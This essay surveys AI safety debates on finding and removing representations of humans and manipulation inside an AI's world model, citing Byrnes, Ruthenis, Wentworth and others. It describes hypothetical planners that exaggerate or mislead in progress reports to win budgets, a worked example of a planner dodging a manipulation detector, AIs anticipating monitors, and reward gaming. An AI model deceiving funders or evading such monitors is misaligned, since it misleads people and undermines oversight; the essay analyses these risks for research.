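# Finding representations of humans and manipulation inside a learned world model: methods and limits

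## The proposal to find humans and manipulation inside an AI's world model

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state changes. The system can use it to compare courses of action before taking any of them. People are part of those surroundings, so a good enough world model will represent them too, including what persuades, misleads or pressures them. AI safety researchers have therefore discussed a safeguard that would locate the parts of the model that represent humans and ways of manipulating them, then monitor those parts, penalise plans that use them, or remove them. They disagree about whether this is possible and whether it would help. The working definition of manipulation here is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own reasoning, though there are serious alternatives.

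Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a better solar cell. A planner proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the result of each sequence, and a value function scores the predicted results by the cell's efficiency. Some plans concern materials and coatings, while others concern experiments, which require money and laboratory time that people control. If the world model predicts that an exaggerated progress report would double the budget, and that a doubled budget would lead to a better cell, then the plan with the exaggerated report scores higher than the plan with the honest one, even though deception isn't part of the goal.

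Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, used the solar cell as an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. He did so in a reply under Johannes C. Mayer's post *Goal: Understand Intelligence* on the online forum LessWrong. He also argued that an algorithm needs no special ability to learn about humans. In his view, an algorithm that can look at a street and learn that there are cars will also learn that there are humans, and one that can work out how an engine works can work out human psychology.

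This argument is about a capable, general planner, and no experiment supports it. It assumes that the planner's search is wide enough to reach plans that involve people, and that its value function does not already penalize such plans. A chess program's search never reaches plans involving people because its world model contains only a board.

### Where the idea comes from

Mayer's post described a project at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme. The project aimed to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of letting training produce them, so that people could reason about the resulting system. In the discussion below the post, which was under way by 7 November 2024, Mayer suggested that someone who knew how a system stores its concepts could write a general algorithm to pick out the minimum set of concepts a task requires. He thought that for very many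 problems this would leave the AI "unable to think about things like human manipulation", even if the learned world model still contained that knowledge. He granted that the method would be imperfect.

Mayer's version includes only the concepts the task requires, so it never has to locate manipulation. The solar cell example was the answer to this: if the best way to get a better cell involves the people who fund the laboratory, the list of concepts needed for the best cell will include people. Byrnes went on to consider three other routes. Developers could remove humans from the training data, which he said brings its own problems. They could build "humans" by hand as a separate module, though humans might then also turn up in the other modules. The third route is the proposal in its plainest form, and Byrnes doubts it. Developers could try to find humans and human manipulation in the finished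 world model, "but then we have interpretability challenges" (interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of an AI system represent and compute).

The idea of building AI that does not model people at all predates this proposal. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urged researchers to put more effort into safe designs that work without models of humans. MIRI shared the argument in its *February 2019 Newsletter*.

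Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason concerns audits. Suppose a city wants an advanced AI to design its transit network. Officials first test the system on invented cities, and the results seem sensible and come with supporting metrics. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, because nothing in the system could have shaped the output to suit the reviewers. If it does model people, the output may match what reviewers approve of but not what the city needs. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent.

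They also worried about ordinary bugs. They wrote, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small design error could turn a system that predicts people accurately into one that uses those predictions against them.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that avoiding human models would be difficult. A transit network is for people, so even a description of the task has to refer to them. Abstract puzzles reveal some information about whoever set them. It is also unclear how to fully specify a useful task without relying on a model of what humans mean. They concluded that a developer should choose early between modelling humans very well and not modelling them at all. They also noted that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

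Large language models learn models of humans from human text, so anyone who now wants the benefits that Kumar and Garrabrant described has to remove or isolate those models after training. By their reasoning, partial removal would be much less useful than complete removal, because any remaining knowledge of the reviewers could still shape the output.

### Separate and implicit world models

The difficulty of the search depends partly on how the system acquired its world model. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error with the help of a predictive model, and the designers decide where that model goes. In the well-known Dreamer agents, for example, one module learns to predict the results of the agent's actions, and the agent then practises on sequences that this module generates. Engineers know where the module is, but it is a large block of learned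 numbers, and knowing its location does not tell them which of those numbers represent a person.

A language model has no such module. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and any world model it has is implicit in its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It also has no clear separation between the world model, the planner and the value function. Some researchers doubt that there is one coherent model to find. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without having learned a consistent street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed. Such systems seem to learn what the article calls "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb. If knowledge of people has the same form, a search for the model's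 representation of humans may find hundreds of partial representations.

To settle such questions by experiment, researchers need a definition that they can test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, supply one. Treat a network as a function and stop it partway. The world is in some state *w*. An observation process *α*, such as a camera, turns *w* into an input, and the first part of the network, *f₁*, turns that input into an internal state. The internal state contains a world model if there is a simple readout function *g* such that

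*g*(*f₁*(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*),

where *φ* is a simple description of the world, ideally one that a person can understand. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. Here *w* is the state of a real living room, and *φ*(*w*) is the robot's state on a floor plan. The network has a world model if a simple calculation on its internal numbers recovers what a person would mark on the plan.

Both functions have to be simple, because a complex enough readout could compute the position by itself, even if the network did not represent it. The definition covers only the current state of the world. A planner also needs to predict the effects of actions, which Li and colleagues leave to later work.

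### Activations, directions and features

The internal state in that definition is an activation, the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer (one stage of its processing) for one position in the input. When the input is a sentence, each word or word fragment is a position with its own list at every layer. A pattern in these numbers, or in the network's weights, is a representation if it carries information about something and later computation can use it.

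The smallest representation of a human state of mind that Li and colleagues discuss is the value of a single neuron. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron whose value tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, though the network hadn't been trained to model reviewers. A representation of one mood is much simpler than a working theory of how to influence people, but the result shows that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of something about people that an outsider can read.

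More often a concept is represented by a direction, a vector in the space of possible activations that combines many entries. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, the steps from "France" to "Paris" and from "Japan" to "Tokyo" are roughly the same, so one direction represents the relation between a country and its capital. A feature is one unit of meaning that a network stores in this way, such as "this sentence is a request".

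Networks can store more features than an activation has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, an activation of two numbers, drawn as an arrow on paper, can store the features physics, money and persuasion as three directions of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two. When money alone is active at strength 1, a readout along the money direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −0.5. If the network treats negative readouts as zero, it recovers the right answer, and the scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. But if a safety team deletes the persuasion direction from every activation, the readout for money drops from 1 to 0.75, because the two directions overlap. In real networks, with thousands of dimensions, individual overlaps can be far smaller, but there are also many more features that a deletion could disturb.

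A deletion of that kind is an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation to see what the network then does. Removing a direction is called ablation, and strengthening it is called steering. With the robot vacuum, a researcher might overwrite the numbers that seem to encode its position and watch whether it turns as if it were somewhere else. If it drives on as before, it may not use those numbers to drive, even if the researcher can read its position from them.

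### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Putting the proposal into practice takes four separate tasks, and a team can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The first step is to find a candidate representation. The contents of a learned world model are unlabelled, and Byrnes pictures them as a giant data structure full of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property from labelled examples, such as passages that people have marked as manipulative or not. A probe with high accuracy gives them a direction in the activations to examine.

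The team must then show that the candidate represents the right concept. A direction that separates manipulative passages from others might represent emotional language or sales talk. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post that Byrnes and Mayer argued over, illustrates the difficulty with a textbook diagram in which season affects rain and sprinkler use, and both of these affect whether the pavement is wet. If every label is replaced with a random string, the mathematics works exactly as before. A node labelled "tree" therefore needs the same checking as an anonymous neuron, and so does a direction labelled "manipulation". Mayer rejected the post's conclusion, arguing that some structures are easier for people to follow than others. That may be so, but the labels in an easily followed structure still need checking.

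Li and colleagues add a control, which is to test an equally simple readout of the raw input. If it predicts the property just as well, the network need not have learned anything about that property. They point out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough social and geographical information. A manipulation probe could likewise pass an accuracy test just by responding to words like "trick" and "secretly". Interventions can also show whether the network uses what the probe reads. A later paper questioned even the reviewer-mood neuron's role in its network's predictions, but the results were unclear.

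A single good experiment can show that a representation matters, but no single experiment can show that nothing else does the same job, because that requires evidence about the whole rest of the system. Even if the team correctly identifies the planner's concept of manipulation and deletes it, the world model may still hold a statistical link between the tone of progress reports and the size of next year's budget. That link doesn't involve minds or deceit, but it is enough for the planner to arrive at the exaggerated report. Kumar and Garrabrant's implicit human models are a problem of this type, and Byrnes's remark about humans turning up in other modules describes another.

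After finding a representation of humans or manipulation, developers can monitor it, penalize plans that activate it, or remove it. Monitoring leaves the planner unchanged, so someone has to decide what to do when the representation activates. A penalty lowers the score of plans that activate the representation, which favors any plan that gets the same budget without activating it. Removal prevents honest uses of the representation as well as dishonest ones. A system that cannot represent people cannot predict that householders will refuse a panel that is too heavy for their roofs, or that an installer will misread a warning label.

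Optimists think a world model can be read concept by concept, so researchers could, with enough work, locate people and manipulation in it. Sceptics, including Byrnes, expect the search to fail in a system capable enough to be dangerous, or expect that finding these concepts would not stop the harmful plans. Others would build detectors for particular kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to interpret the whole model. Still others would design training to keep knowledge of people in a separate part of the model, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

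## The view that a world model can be read concept by concept

The main text for this view is Thane Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, imagines tools that let designers read and edit an advanced AI's world model but no other part of it, so its plans and values would stay opaque. Designers could inspect the system's knowledge, add or remove concepts, and perhaps run the model forward to see its predictions. Ruthenis argues that this would be enough for robust alignment, meaning that designers could reliably get the system to pursue what they intend. Finding the concepts "human" and "manipulation" would be a small part of this programme.

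The argument starts from the claim that different learners arrive at the same useful concepts. Ruthenis adds that many parts of a mind have to read the world model, so its contents need a consistent format. On this view, anyone who works out the format could decode the whole model at once. Designers could then aim the AI at things in its world model instead of at measurements that stand in for them.

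### Why different learners might form the same concepts

The claim about shared concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) uses the example of a gear. A gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones.

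A box of gas illustrates why different minds might summarize the world in the same way. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so an observer's knowledge of the starting state soon stops helping with prediction, except for a few quantities that stay fixed. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth argues that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all arrive at the same summary: the energy, the number of particles and the volume. The physics of the gas determines this summary, regardless of the observer's design.

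Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept must translate into another's. Suppose that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, *X₁* and *X₂*, but explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing. Each agent's latent accounts for everything that *X₁* and *X₂* have in common, so that given its value the two are independent. This condition is called mediation. Alice's latent *Λ* also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, if either observable is enough to determine it:

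*Λ* = *f₁*(*X₁*) = *f₂*(*X₂*).

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other.

If Alice's latent meets both conditions, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Both observables carry the information in Alice's latent, and any information they share has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent contains it too. Alice has this guarantee only if each observable determines her latent, because Bob could use *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his. Wentworth and Lorell show that if each observable leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's latent, Bob's latent also leaves only a little.

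If Alice stands for people and Bob for an AI, this is close to what a search for human concepts needs. It is less clear that manipulation qualifies. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be an adviser's conversations with two clients, and let the latent be whether the adviser is manipulating them. Redundancy requires each conversation to reveal the latent on its own, but a skilled manipulator's conversation can look just like honest advice. Other observables might work better, and a concept that doesn't qualify may still translate, though the theorem alone doesn't guarantee it.

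The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the translation is. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model required a simple readout, whereas Wentworth and Lorell prove only that some function for it exists. Wentworth accepts that natural latents explain much more about which information a mind needs than about how it represents that information. At the end of 2025, he still described how networks store the structure of their surroundings as a wide-open question.

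As evidence that minds converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. They also cite the human-readable structure that researchers find in neural networks and the success of grafting and merging networks. *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, also describes how the company's researchers recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

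These results make some convergence likely, but they provide little evidence about social concepts such as manipulation. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by someone working through Wentworth's mathematics, complains that the worked examples are mostly gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship or loyalty.

### Decoding a common format

Even if an AI shares our concepts, an engineer has to find them among billions of numbers. Ruthenis begins to address this problem in an earlier post, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, which describes a customer ordering sculptures from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them, provided that "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are very many, the orders will describe features, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Each part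 of the message has to keep its meaning from one order to the next, so an outsider who learns the rules can read every order.

An AI's planner draws on its world model, and because the facts that will matter to a goal can't be known in advance, it needs access to all of them in a form it can use. Ruthenis expects the world model to resemble an unknown programming language, which is hard to work out but only has to be worked out once, after which every program written in it is readable. Ruthenis expects the AI's learned rules of thumb to be more like programs made by randomly altering machine code until they happened to work, so that the reader has to start almost from nothing with each one.

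A commenter who had spent five years reading the source code of a MySQL database engine doubted that working systems divide so neatly. The commenter cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and resulted from 20 years of optimization, and suspected that training would also use whatever shortcut was easiest. Another commenter replied that even this function's comments divide it into five phases. Both argued from code that people wrote, which is weak evidence about networks. A bigger difficulty is that Ruthenis expects each rule of thumb to learn to read the world model in its own way. That leaves the planner as the main reason to expect a common format, and a language model has no clearly separate planner.

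Ruthenis concedes that the language models of the time did not seem to have a unified world model. ROME, a technique for editing facts in a language model, can move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model answers questions about the tower as if it stood there, but questions about Rome do not lead it to mention the tower. Similarly, an edit to a fact about cheese does not carry over to particular cheeses. A system that stored all its information about Rome in one place should not behave like this. Ruthenis suspects that no unified model has been found partly because researchers have failed to see it, and partly because such a model becomes useful only at a higher level of capability. The second explanation makes the theory hard to refute, since any failure to find a unified model could mean that the system was not capable enough.

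We can expect unification later because separate activities start to affect each other. An AI that plays chess and also argues with people can keep two unconnected models if the activities never overlap. Once its opponent can talk to it during a match, the opponent's moves reveal something about how they think, and an argument may distract them, so the AI could start one to win more easily. Ruthenis uses this example to show why a planner needs all its knowledge in one place, but starting the argument is also a small case of manipulation. If Ruthenis is right, the planning ability that makes an AI good at manipulation also tends to make its world model readable.

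Goodfire is similarly optimistic without relying on a universal format. Its reason is that researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a living brain. Goodfire expects automated methods to sort through a model's features in bulk. Ruthenis thinks manual, feature-by-feature work on an advanced AI would be hopeless because there are too many features, so the two views differ on how much automation can do.

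### Pointing an AI at what people mean

A readable world model would help with what Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that learns a person's preferences by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In some of the worlds, a genocide is under way somewhere the pictures seldom show. The person ranks a world low only when mass graves appear, usually in a news broadcast, so the AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news.

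The person cares about the killings, which they infer from what they see, but the AI has access only to their reactions to pictures. Human values depend on latent variables like this, such as whether a stranger is really happy. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in our own models. Sometimes none do, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. A concept like "tree" probably does have a corresponding variable, because examining one tree helps anyone predict what the next will be like.

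A penalty on manipulation raises the same problem. Suppose designers train the solar cell planner by penalising progress reports that reviewers flag as misleading. The planner may learn to write misleading reports that reviewers don't flag. If designers could read the world model, they could instead penalise differences between what the planner predicts the reviewers will believe and what it predicts is true.

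Ruthenis describes several ways to use such access. Designers could fine-tune the AI towards the concept they mean. They could instead keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which avoids any bad goals the old one had formed. With more theory, they might write the planning algorithm by hand. Ruthenis's possible targets include human values, corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction), and an instruction to do what the user means. Removing manipulation is not among the main uses, and it requires different things of the method.

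### What this predicts for "human" and "manipulation"

On the optimistic view, capable systems trained on the same world should each contain a recognisable module for humans, and a tool that finds this module in one system should need little change to find it in another. The same should be true of manipulation if it is a natural abstraction. This part of the view can be tested, and experimenters have looked for readable representations of objects and people in trained networks.

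Ruthenis's own account of how world models are organised complicates the prediction. A learner can group people by country, profession or political movement. Each grouping contains general information about humans, but nobody can recover the concept "mathematician" from a set of nationalities. All these groupings are useful, and a world model could hold several of them.

Ruthenis also expects world models to be lazy in the programmer's sense, working out details only when they are needed. To predict how a particular person will behave, a system takes its general model of human psychology and adds what it knows about that person. It could form a plan to mislead a grant officer in the same way, from general psychology and a few facts about the officer, without any stored entry for manipulation. An engineer who searched the stored concepts would then find the psychology and the facts but not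 the plan. Ruthenis separates the store of concepts from the engine that simulates possible futures, and is less sure that outsiders could read the engine. They could at least see which concepts were active during a simulation, and how strongly.

### Objections to the 2023 argument

One commenter objected that a world model can divide the same physical reality in many ways. Several of the resulting pieces may roughly match what a person means by a word, and the AI may give them different weights. Other divisions will barely appear, depending on how the AI was trained. The commenter concluded that designers have to influence how the model forms as well as read it afterwards.

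Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the layers of abstraction it had a use for, and that "human values" might be as muddled as the commenter feared. Ruthenis expected the other targets to be more concrete, and said that otherwise the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the post takes as a premise, would be false. This does not answer the objection, because the commenter was disputing that premise. The overlapping groupings of people in the post are also a likely source of rough copies.

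Designers need only one good copy of a concept to aim an AI at it, but they need to find every copy to remove it. A monitor attached to one copy will also miss plans that rely on another. The objection is therefore more serious for the safeguard against manipulation than for Ruthenis's main proposal, and anyone who builds the safeguard will need a test for duplicates.

Ruthenis has a better answer to the worry that training will leave out important concepts. In reply to another comment, Ruthenis argued that advanced systems will learn even very complicated concepts, such as human psychology, when a small mistake would ruin their predictions. This is persuasive for any system whose success depends on people, but it doesn't follow that the system will distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. Predicting how a funder will react to a glowing report takes much the same knowledge whether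 the report is true or false.

A third commenter pointed out that two agents with the same concepts and different purposes will behave very differently. Ruthenis replied that this was consistent with the argument, since knowing what a paperclip is does not make anyone want to maximise paperclips. The plan is to interpret the world model and then build a different agent that cares about the right parts of it. This answers the objection if designers replace the old decision-maker. If they keep it, as they would when adding a monitor to an existing system, finding the concept of manipulation proves very little, since any system that understands people well may have it. They would need to know whether a given plan uses the concept, which requires reading the simulation engine, and Ruthenis is less sure they could do that.

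### A world model built to be read

By September 2025, Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* had changed the task from reading the world model inside a trained AI to building a separate one that people can read from the start. This model would have no goals of its own. Scientists would consult it for knowledge that could reduce the danger from advanced AI, such as better interpretability methods or ways to enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

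The method is compression. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would state each shared regularity once and refer back to it. If length is measured in a language that people understand, such as Python, an opaque neural network would be a long description, because every parameter would count towards the total. Ruthenis expects the shortest description to be a hierarchy of concepts in which each step is simple given the ones before, and no piece of information appears in more than one variable. If this worked, it would also deal with the problem of several copies, since general facts about humans would be stored in only one place.

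Ruthenis argues that advanced world models are not inherently messy, citing human world models as a counterexample because people can inspect and reason with their own concepts. But this shows only that a mind can use its own concepts, while the proposal needs outsiders to read them. Ruthenis also argues that symbolic AI's long record of failure reflects its use as a way of learning, and that the new process could learn by any means, provided that its output was symbolic. Finally, Ruthenis argues that translation into a human-readable language adds only a fixed overhead, however large the model. That is true of the description's length, but a short description can still be extremely hard to find.

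Much of the agenda was unfinished when Ruthenis published it. Ruthenis considered the theory of learning a single abstraction well developed, but the theory of recognising the same abstraction in changing data was not yet formal, and there were only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into suitable sets. These problems depend on each other, because a system needs many examples to learn a concept and some concepts to recognise the examples. Ruthenis hoped to succeed in three to five years. A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field and could not see what new method would produce one. Ruthenis offered to give reasons privately.

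Other commenters doubted that a world model could do without an agent. One argued that there are endless things to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, so something has to want certain answers before it can choose what to study. Ruthenis replied that people could make that choice by selecting the data. Another commenter warned that an accurate model of the world must include the agents in it, and that a simulated agent clever enough to suspect it was in a simulation might try to influence the people running it. Ruthenis called this one of the main dangers and proposed to start by leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough to develop the desired technologies. The commenter answered that agents have affected almost everything people observe, so a model without them could be extremely unreliable. Ruthenis's proposal for keeping the readable world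 model safe is therefore close to what Kumar and Garrabrant recommended in 2019, a system that does not model people at all.

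## The view that the search will fail, or will not help

Steven Byrnes doubts that developers could keep a capable AI ignorant of people, or that reading its world model would be enough to make it safe. He gives several independent arguments. A few imply that the search will fail, while others would apply even if it succeeded.

Byrnes is writing about "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever people can do), which *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In such a system, one part proposes thoughts and actions, another estimates how good they are, and both draw on a learned world model. He expects its safety problems to resemble those of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of its game, more than those of a language model. A sympathetic account of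 his work in the magazine Asterisk concedes that his picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety if language models turn out to be enough.

### A tidier format is still too big to read

Mayer thought a world model made of numbered entities would already be a lot of progress, because nobody understands the internal structure of neural networks even that well. His example was modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A neural network does it with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Written in Python, that method is harder to follow than the obvious Python program.

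Byrnes replied that the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters, whereas any system that deals with the real world will have a great many. He suggested that a fairer comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with 5 million lines of Python and a million nonsense variable names. He thought the Python version would be easier to understand, but not by much. He had earlier commented on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that five unlabelled parameters are much easier to interpret than 5,000, but a trillion are hardly easier than a quadrillion. Another commenter there agreed that the difference was one of degree, but thought it might still be large enough to matter.

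Mayer hoped that software could rewrite a learned model into equivalent forms that are easier to follow, much as programmers make code clearer by avoiding the "goto" command. Byrnes answered that the result would be less inscrutable than the original but still inscrutable. The visual world is complex, so an algorithm that captures it can't be arbitrarily simple.

The number of entries doesn't by itself rule out a search, since one person spending a minute on each of the million variable names would finish in about eight working years, and a team or an automated tool could be much faster. A more serious worry for a search for manipulation is that some entries may be too hard to describe. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), Byrnes grants that people might understand any given entry with enough time, but adds that they might not, giving the example of the thousands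 of hard-to-describe rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. If an AI's knowledge of influence takes this form, the searchers may find many small predictions that each look harmless and no entry for manipulation.

If Byrnes is right about scale, people will not read the whole model by hand, even in a tidier format, but a targeted search for a few concepts could still succeed.

### Advice and manipulation can share a format

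Mayer also hoped that someone who understood the system well enough could force its learned data structures into forms that correspond to safety properties. Byrnes thinks the form of the data structures is almost unrelated to safety. He considers the difference between advising a person and manipulating them extremely important, but says it does not depend on whether the system stores its knowledge as links in a graph or in the circuits of a language model. He invited Mayer to assume that the world model was a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and to think for as long as he liked about what this implied for alignment, and guessed that the answer was "very little".

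Mayer answered that he meant the higher-level structure of the program, such as the loop a planner runs to look ahead. Programmers who understand the loop can reduce the number of steps, which makes the system less capable in a controlled way. Byrnes agreed that developers will always be able to make an AI dumber, but thought this would hardly help. Nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes, and it may take fewer than the plan the developers want. In the solar cell example, the planner can get a bigger budget in two steps, by exaggerating a report and waiting for the money. Inventing a better coating may take hundreds of steps, so a limit on steps would rule out the honest plan first.

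This argument counts against Mayer's hope of building safety into the code that generates the world model. It has less force against a search of the finished model, because the searchers would examine what the entries represent, however the system stores them. They could still succeed only if some method can identify manipulation.

Byrnes compared Mayer to someone who expects to find a perpetual motion machine by learning string theory. General principles rule the machine out, so the details of the theory don't matter. But physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many experiments, and Byrnes did not state a comparable law for AI. His analogy explains why he doesn't expect the details to help, but it is not separate evidence for his view.

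### A general learner will learn about people

Byrnes draws on his theory of the brain in claiming that whatever learns about cars and engines will also learn about people. According to Asterisk, the theory holds that the neocortex starts out much like an untrained neural network, as ready to learn to drive as to learn a language. A separate, mostly fixed "steering subsystem" supplies the rewards that determine what it learns. An AI built this way would have no special faculty for understanding people that developers could leave out.

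Developers could try to write a model of humans by hand. Byrnes began his exchange with Mayer with a dilemma about handwritten knowledge. If programmers have to type in facts such as "tires are black", the project is impractical. If they don't, a learning algorithm must discover such facts from unlabelled data, which will also contain evidence about people. A module that learns about laboratories could find that money tends to arrive after meetings, and one that learns about streets could find that cars stop when somebody steps off the kerb. The developers would then have several unlabelled models of people in addition to the labelled one they wrote.

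If this is right, developers can't rely on the system's architecture to keep out knowledge of people, though they could still filter the training data and accept the drawbacks. The argument is mildly encouraging for a team searching for the system's model of humans, since it implies that one exists. To remove that model, though, the team would have to find the other copies too.

The argument doesn't show how much a system will learn about people. Asterisk points out that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. The two species have innate rewards that direct them towards different things. So on Byrnes's own theory, designers who choose an AI's rewards should have some influence over how much it learns about people, unless its task gives it a reason to study them anyway.

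### Why planning returns to people

Most ambitious tasks give an AI a reason to gather resources such as money and influence, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Byrnes expects this only if the AI cares about the state of the world in the future, usually weeks or months ahead or longer, so that the resources have time to become useful. He calls these preferences consequentialist. An AI that cares only about following a procedure correctly today has much less reason to gather resources.

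Byrnes thinks planning and reinforcement learning are ruthless by default, because they are designed to find whatever actions score highest. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent ran up points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), he argues that the same pressure distorts rules about people, so that a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of an AI whose real goal is to please people with its answer. If they ask it for a plan to make superintelligence safe, it will try to convince them that its plan is correct, whether or not it is.

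A penalty on manipulation would face the same pressure. Suppose an honest progress report leads to a solar cell with 24% efficiency, and an exaggerated one leads to 26%. A third report, which contains only true statements but leaves the funder with a false impression, leads to 25.5%. The developers use a detector to rate the manipulation in each plan from 0 to 1, and subtract five times this rating from the plan's score.

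| Report | Efficiency (%) | Detector rating | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Exaggerated | 26 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| True but misleading | 25.5 | 0.1 | 25 |

The planner switches from the exaggerated report to the misleading one. The developers can train the detector on that case too, but a bigger budget still leads to a better cell, so the planner will keep finding other ways to influence the funder.

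The developers are also people in the world model. When an agent misbehaves now, its programmers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes says that this works well and will keep working for a while, but argues that it will fail once a planner can anticipate the programmers and prepare for them, just as someone packs a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. If such a planner knew about a manipulation monitor, it would prepare for that too.

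This is the most damaging of Byrnes's arguments, because it would apply even if the search succeeded completely. The harmful plan comes from the goal and from ordinary knowledge of cause and effect, so the planner can reach it without using the concept the developers found. But the argument depends on what the AI cares about, and Byrnes rejects the idea that a powerful AI must care only about outcomes. People care about both outcomes and how they behave, and their societies still developed science and the global economy. He thinks brain-like AGI could have a similar mix of preferences, though how to build it is an open problem. He also thinks an AI with no preferences about outcomes would achieve little, and that its developers would lose to a less cautious competitor. The boat example is also weak evidence about manipulation, because the boat exploited a scoring rule and there was nobody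 to deceive.

Researchers disagree about how far the argument applies to language models. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that these models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. He expects the danger to come when developers add powerful consequentialist planning or replace language models with something else. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the models' training, so Byrnes should be less sure that imitation explains their abilities. Another thought that training in good character would more likely than not hold, producing AIs that pursue ambitious goals as a decent scientist or entrepreneur does.

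A partial restriction may still be useful. Mayer claimed only that limiting an AI's concepts would work for very many problems, and this is reasonable for narrow questions. If the engineer asks which of 500 coatings absorbs the most light, the AI doesn't need to win a budget or think about funders. But such tasks were the least likely to lead to manipulation even without the restriction. The restriction is a much greater handicap when the engineer wants the AI to run the whole research programme.

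### A map of a model that keeps learning

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to keep learning after its developers release it, so a map of its world model made before release would gradually go out of date. He compares the developers to parents, who can often shape a child's behaviour at home but find that the adult has settled into very different habits after years in a distant city. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, he asks whether developers would have to keep pausing the system to study it again, and whether they would then lose to a more careless firm that lets its AGI run at full speed. He guesses that a person at work consults their world model about five times a second and edits it just as often. At that rate, an AI would make 18,000 edits an hour.

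In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes said he thought that repeating an AI's character training as it learns would gradually stop working. When such training teaches a model to be honest, it relies on what the model learned from human text about how people who call themselves honest behave, and continual learning would dilute that knowledge. Developers could instead train the model against a fixed judge, but strong training teaches the model to fool the judge, and weak training may be unable to correct a model that has drifted a long way. Developers would face the same choice with a manipulation detector. If they freeze it, the representations it reads may change, and if they keep updating it, they need a steady supply of trustworthy labels.

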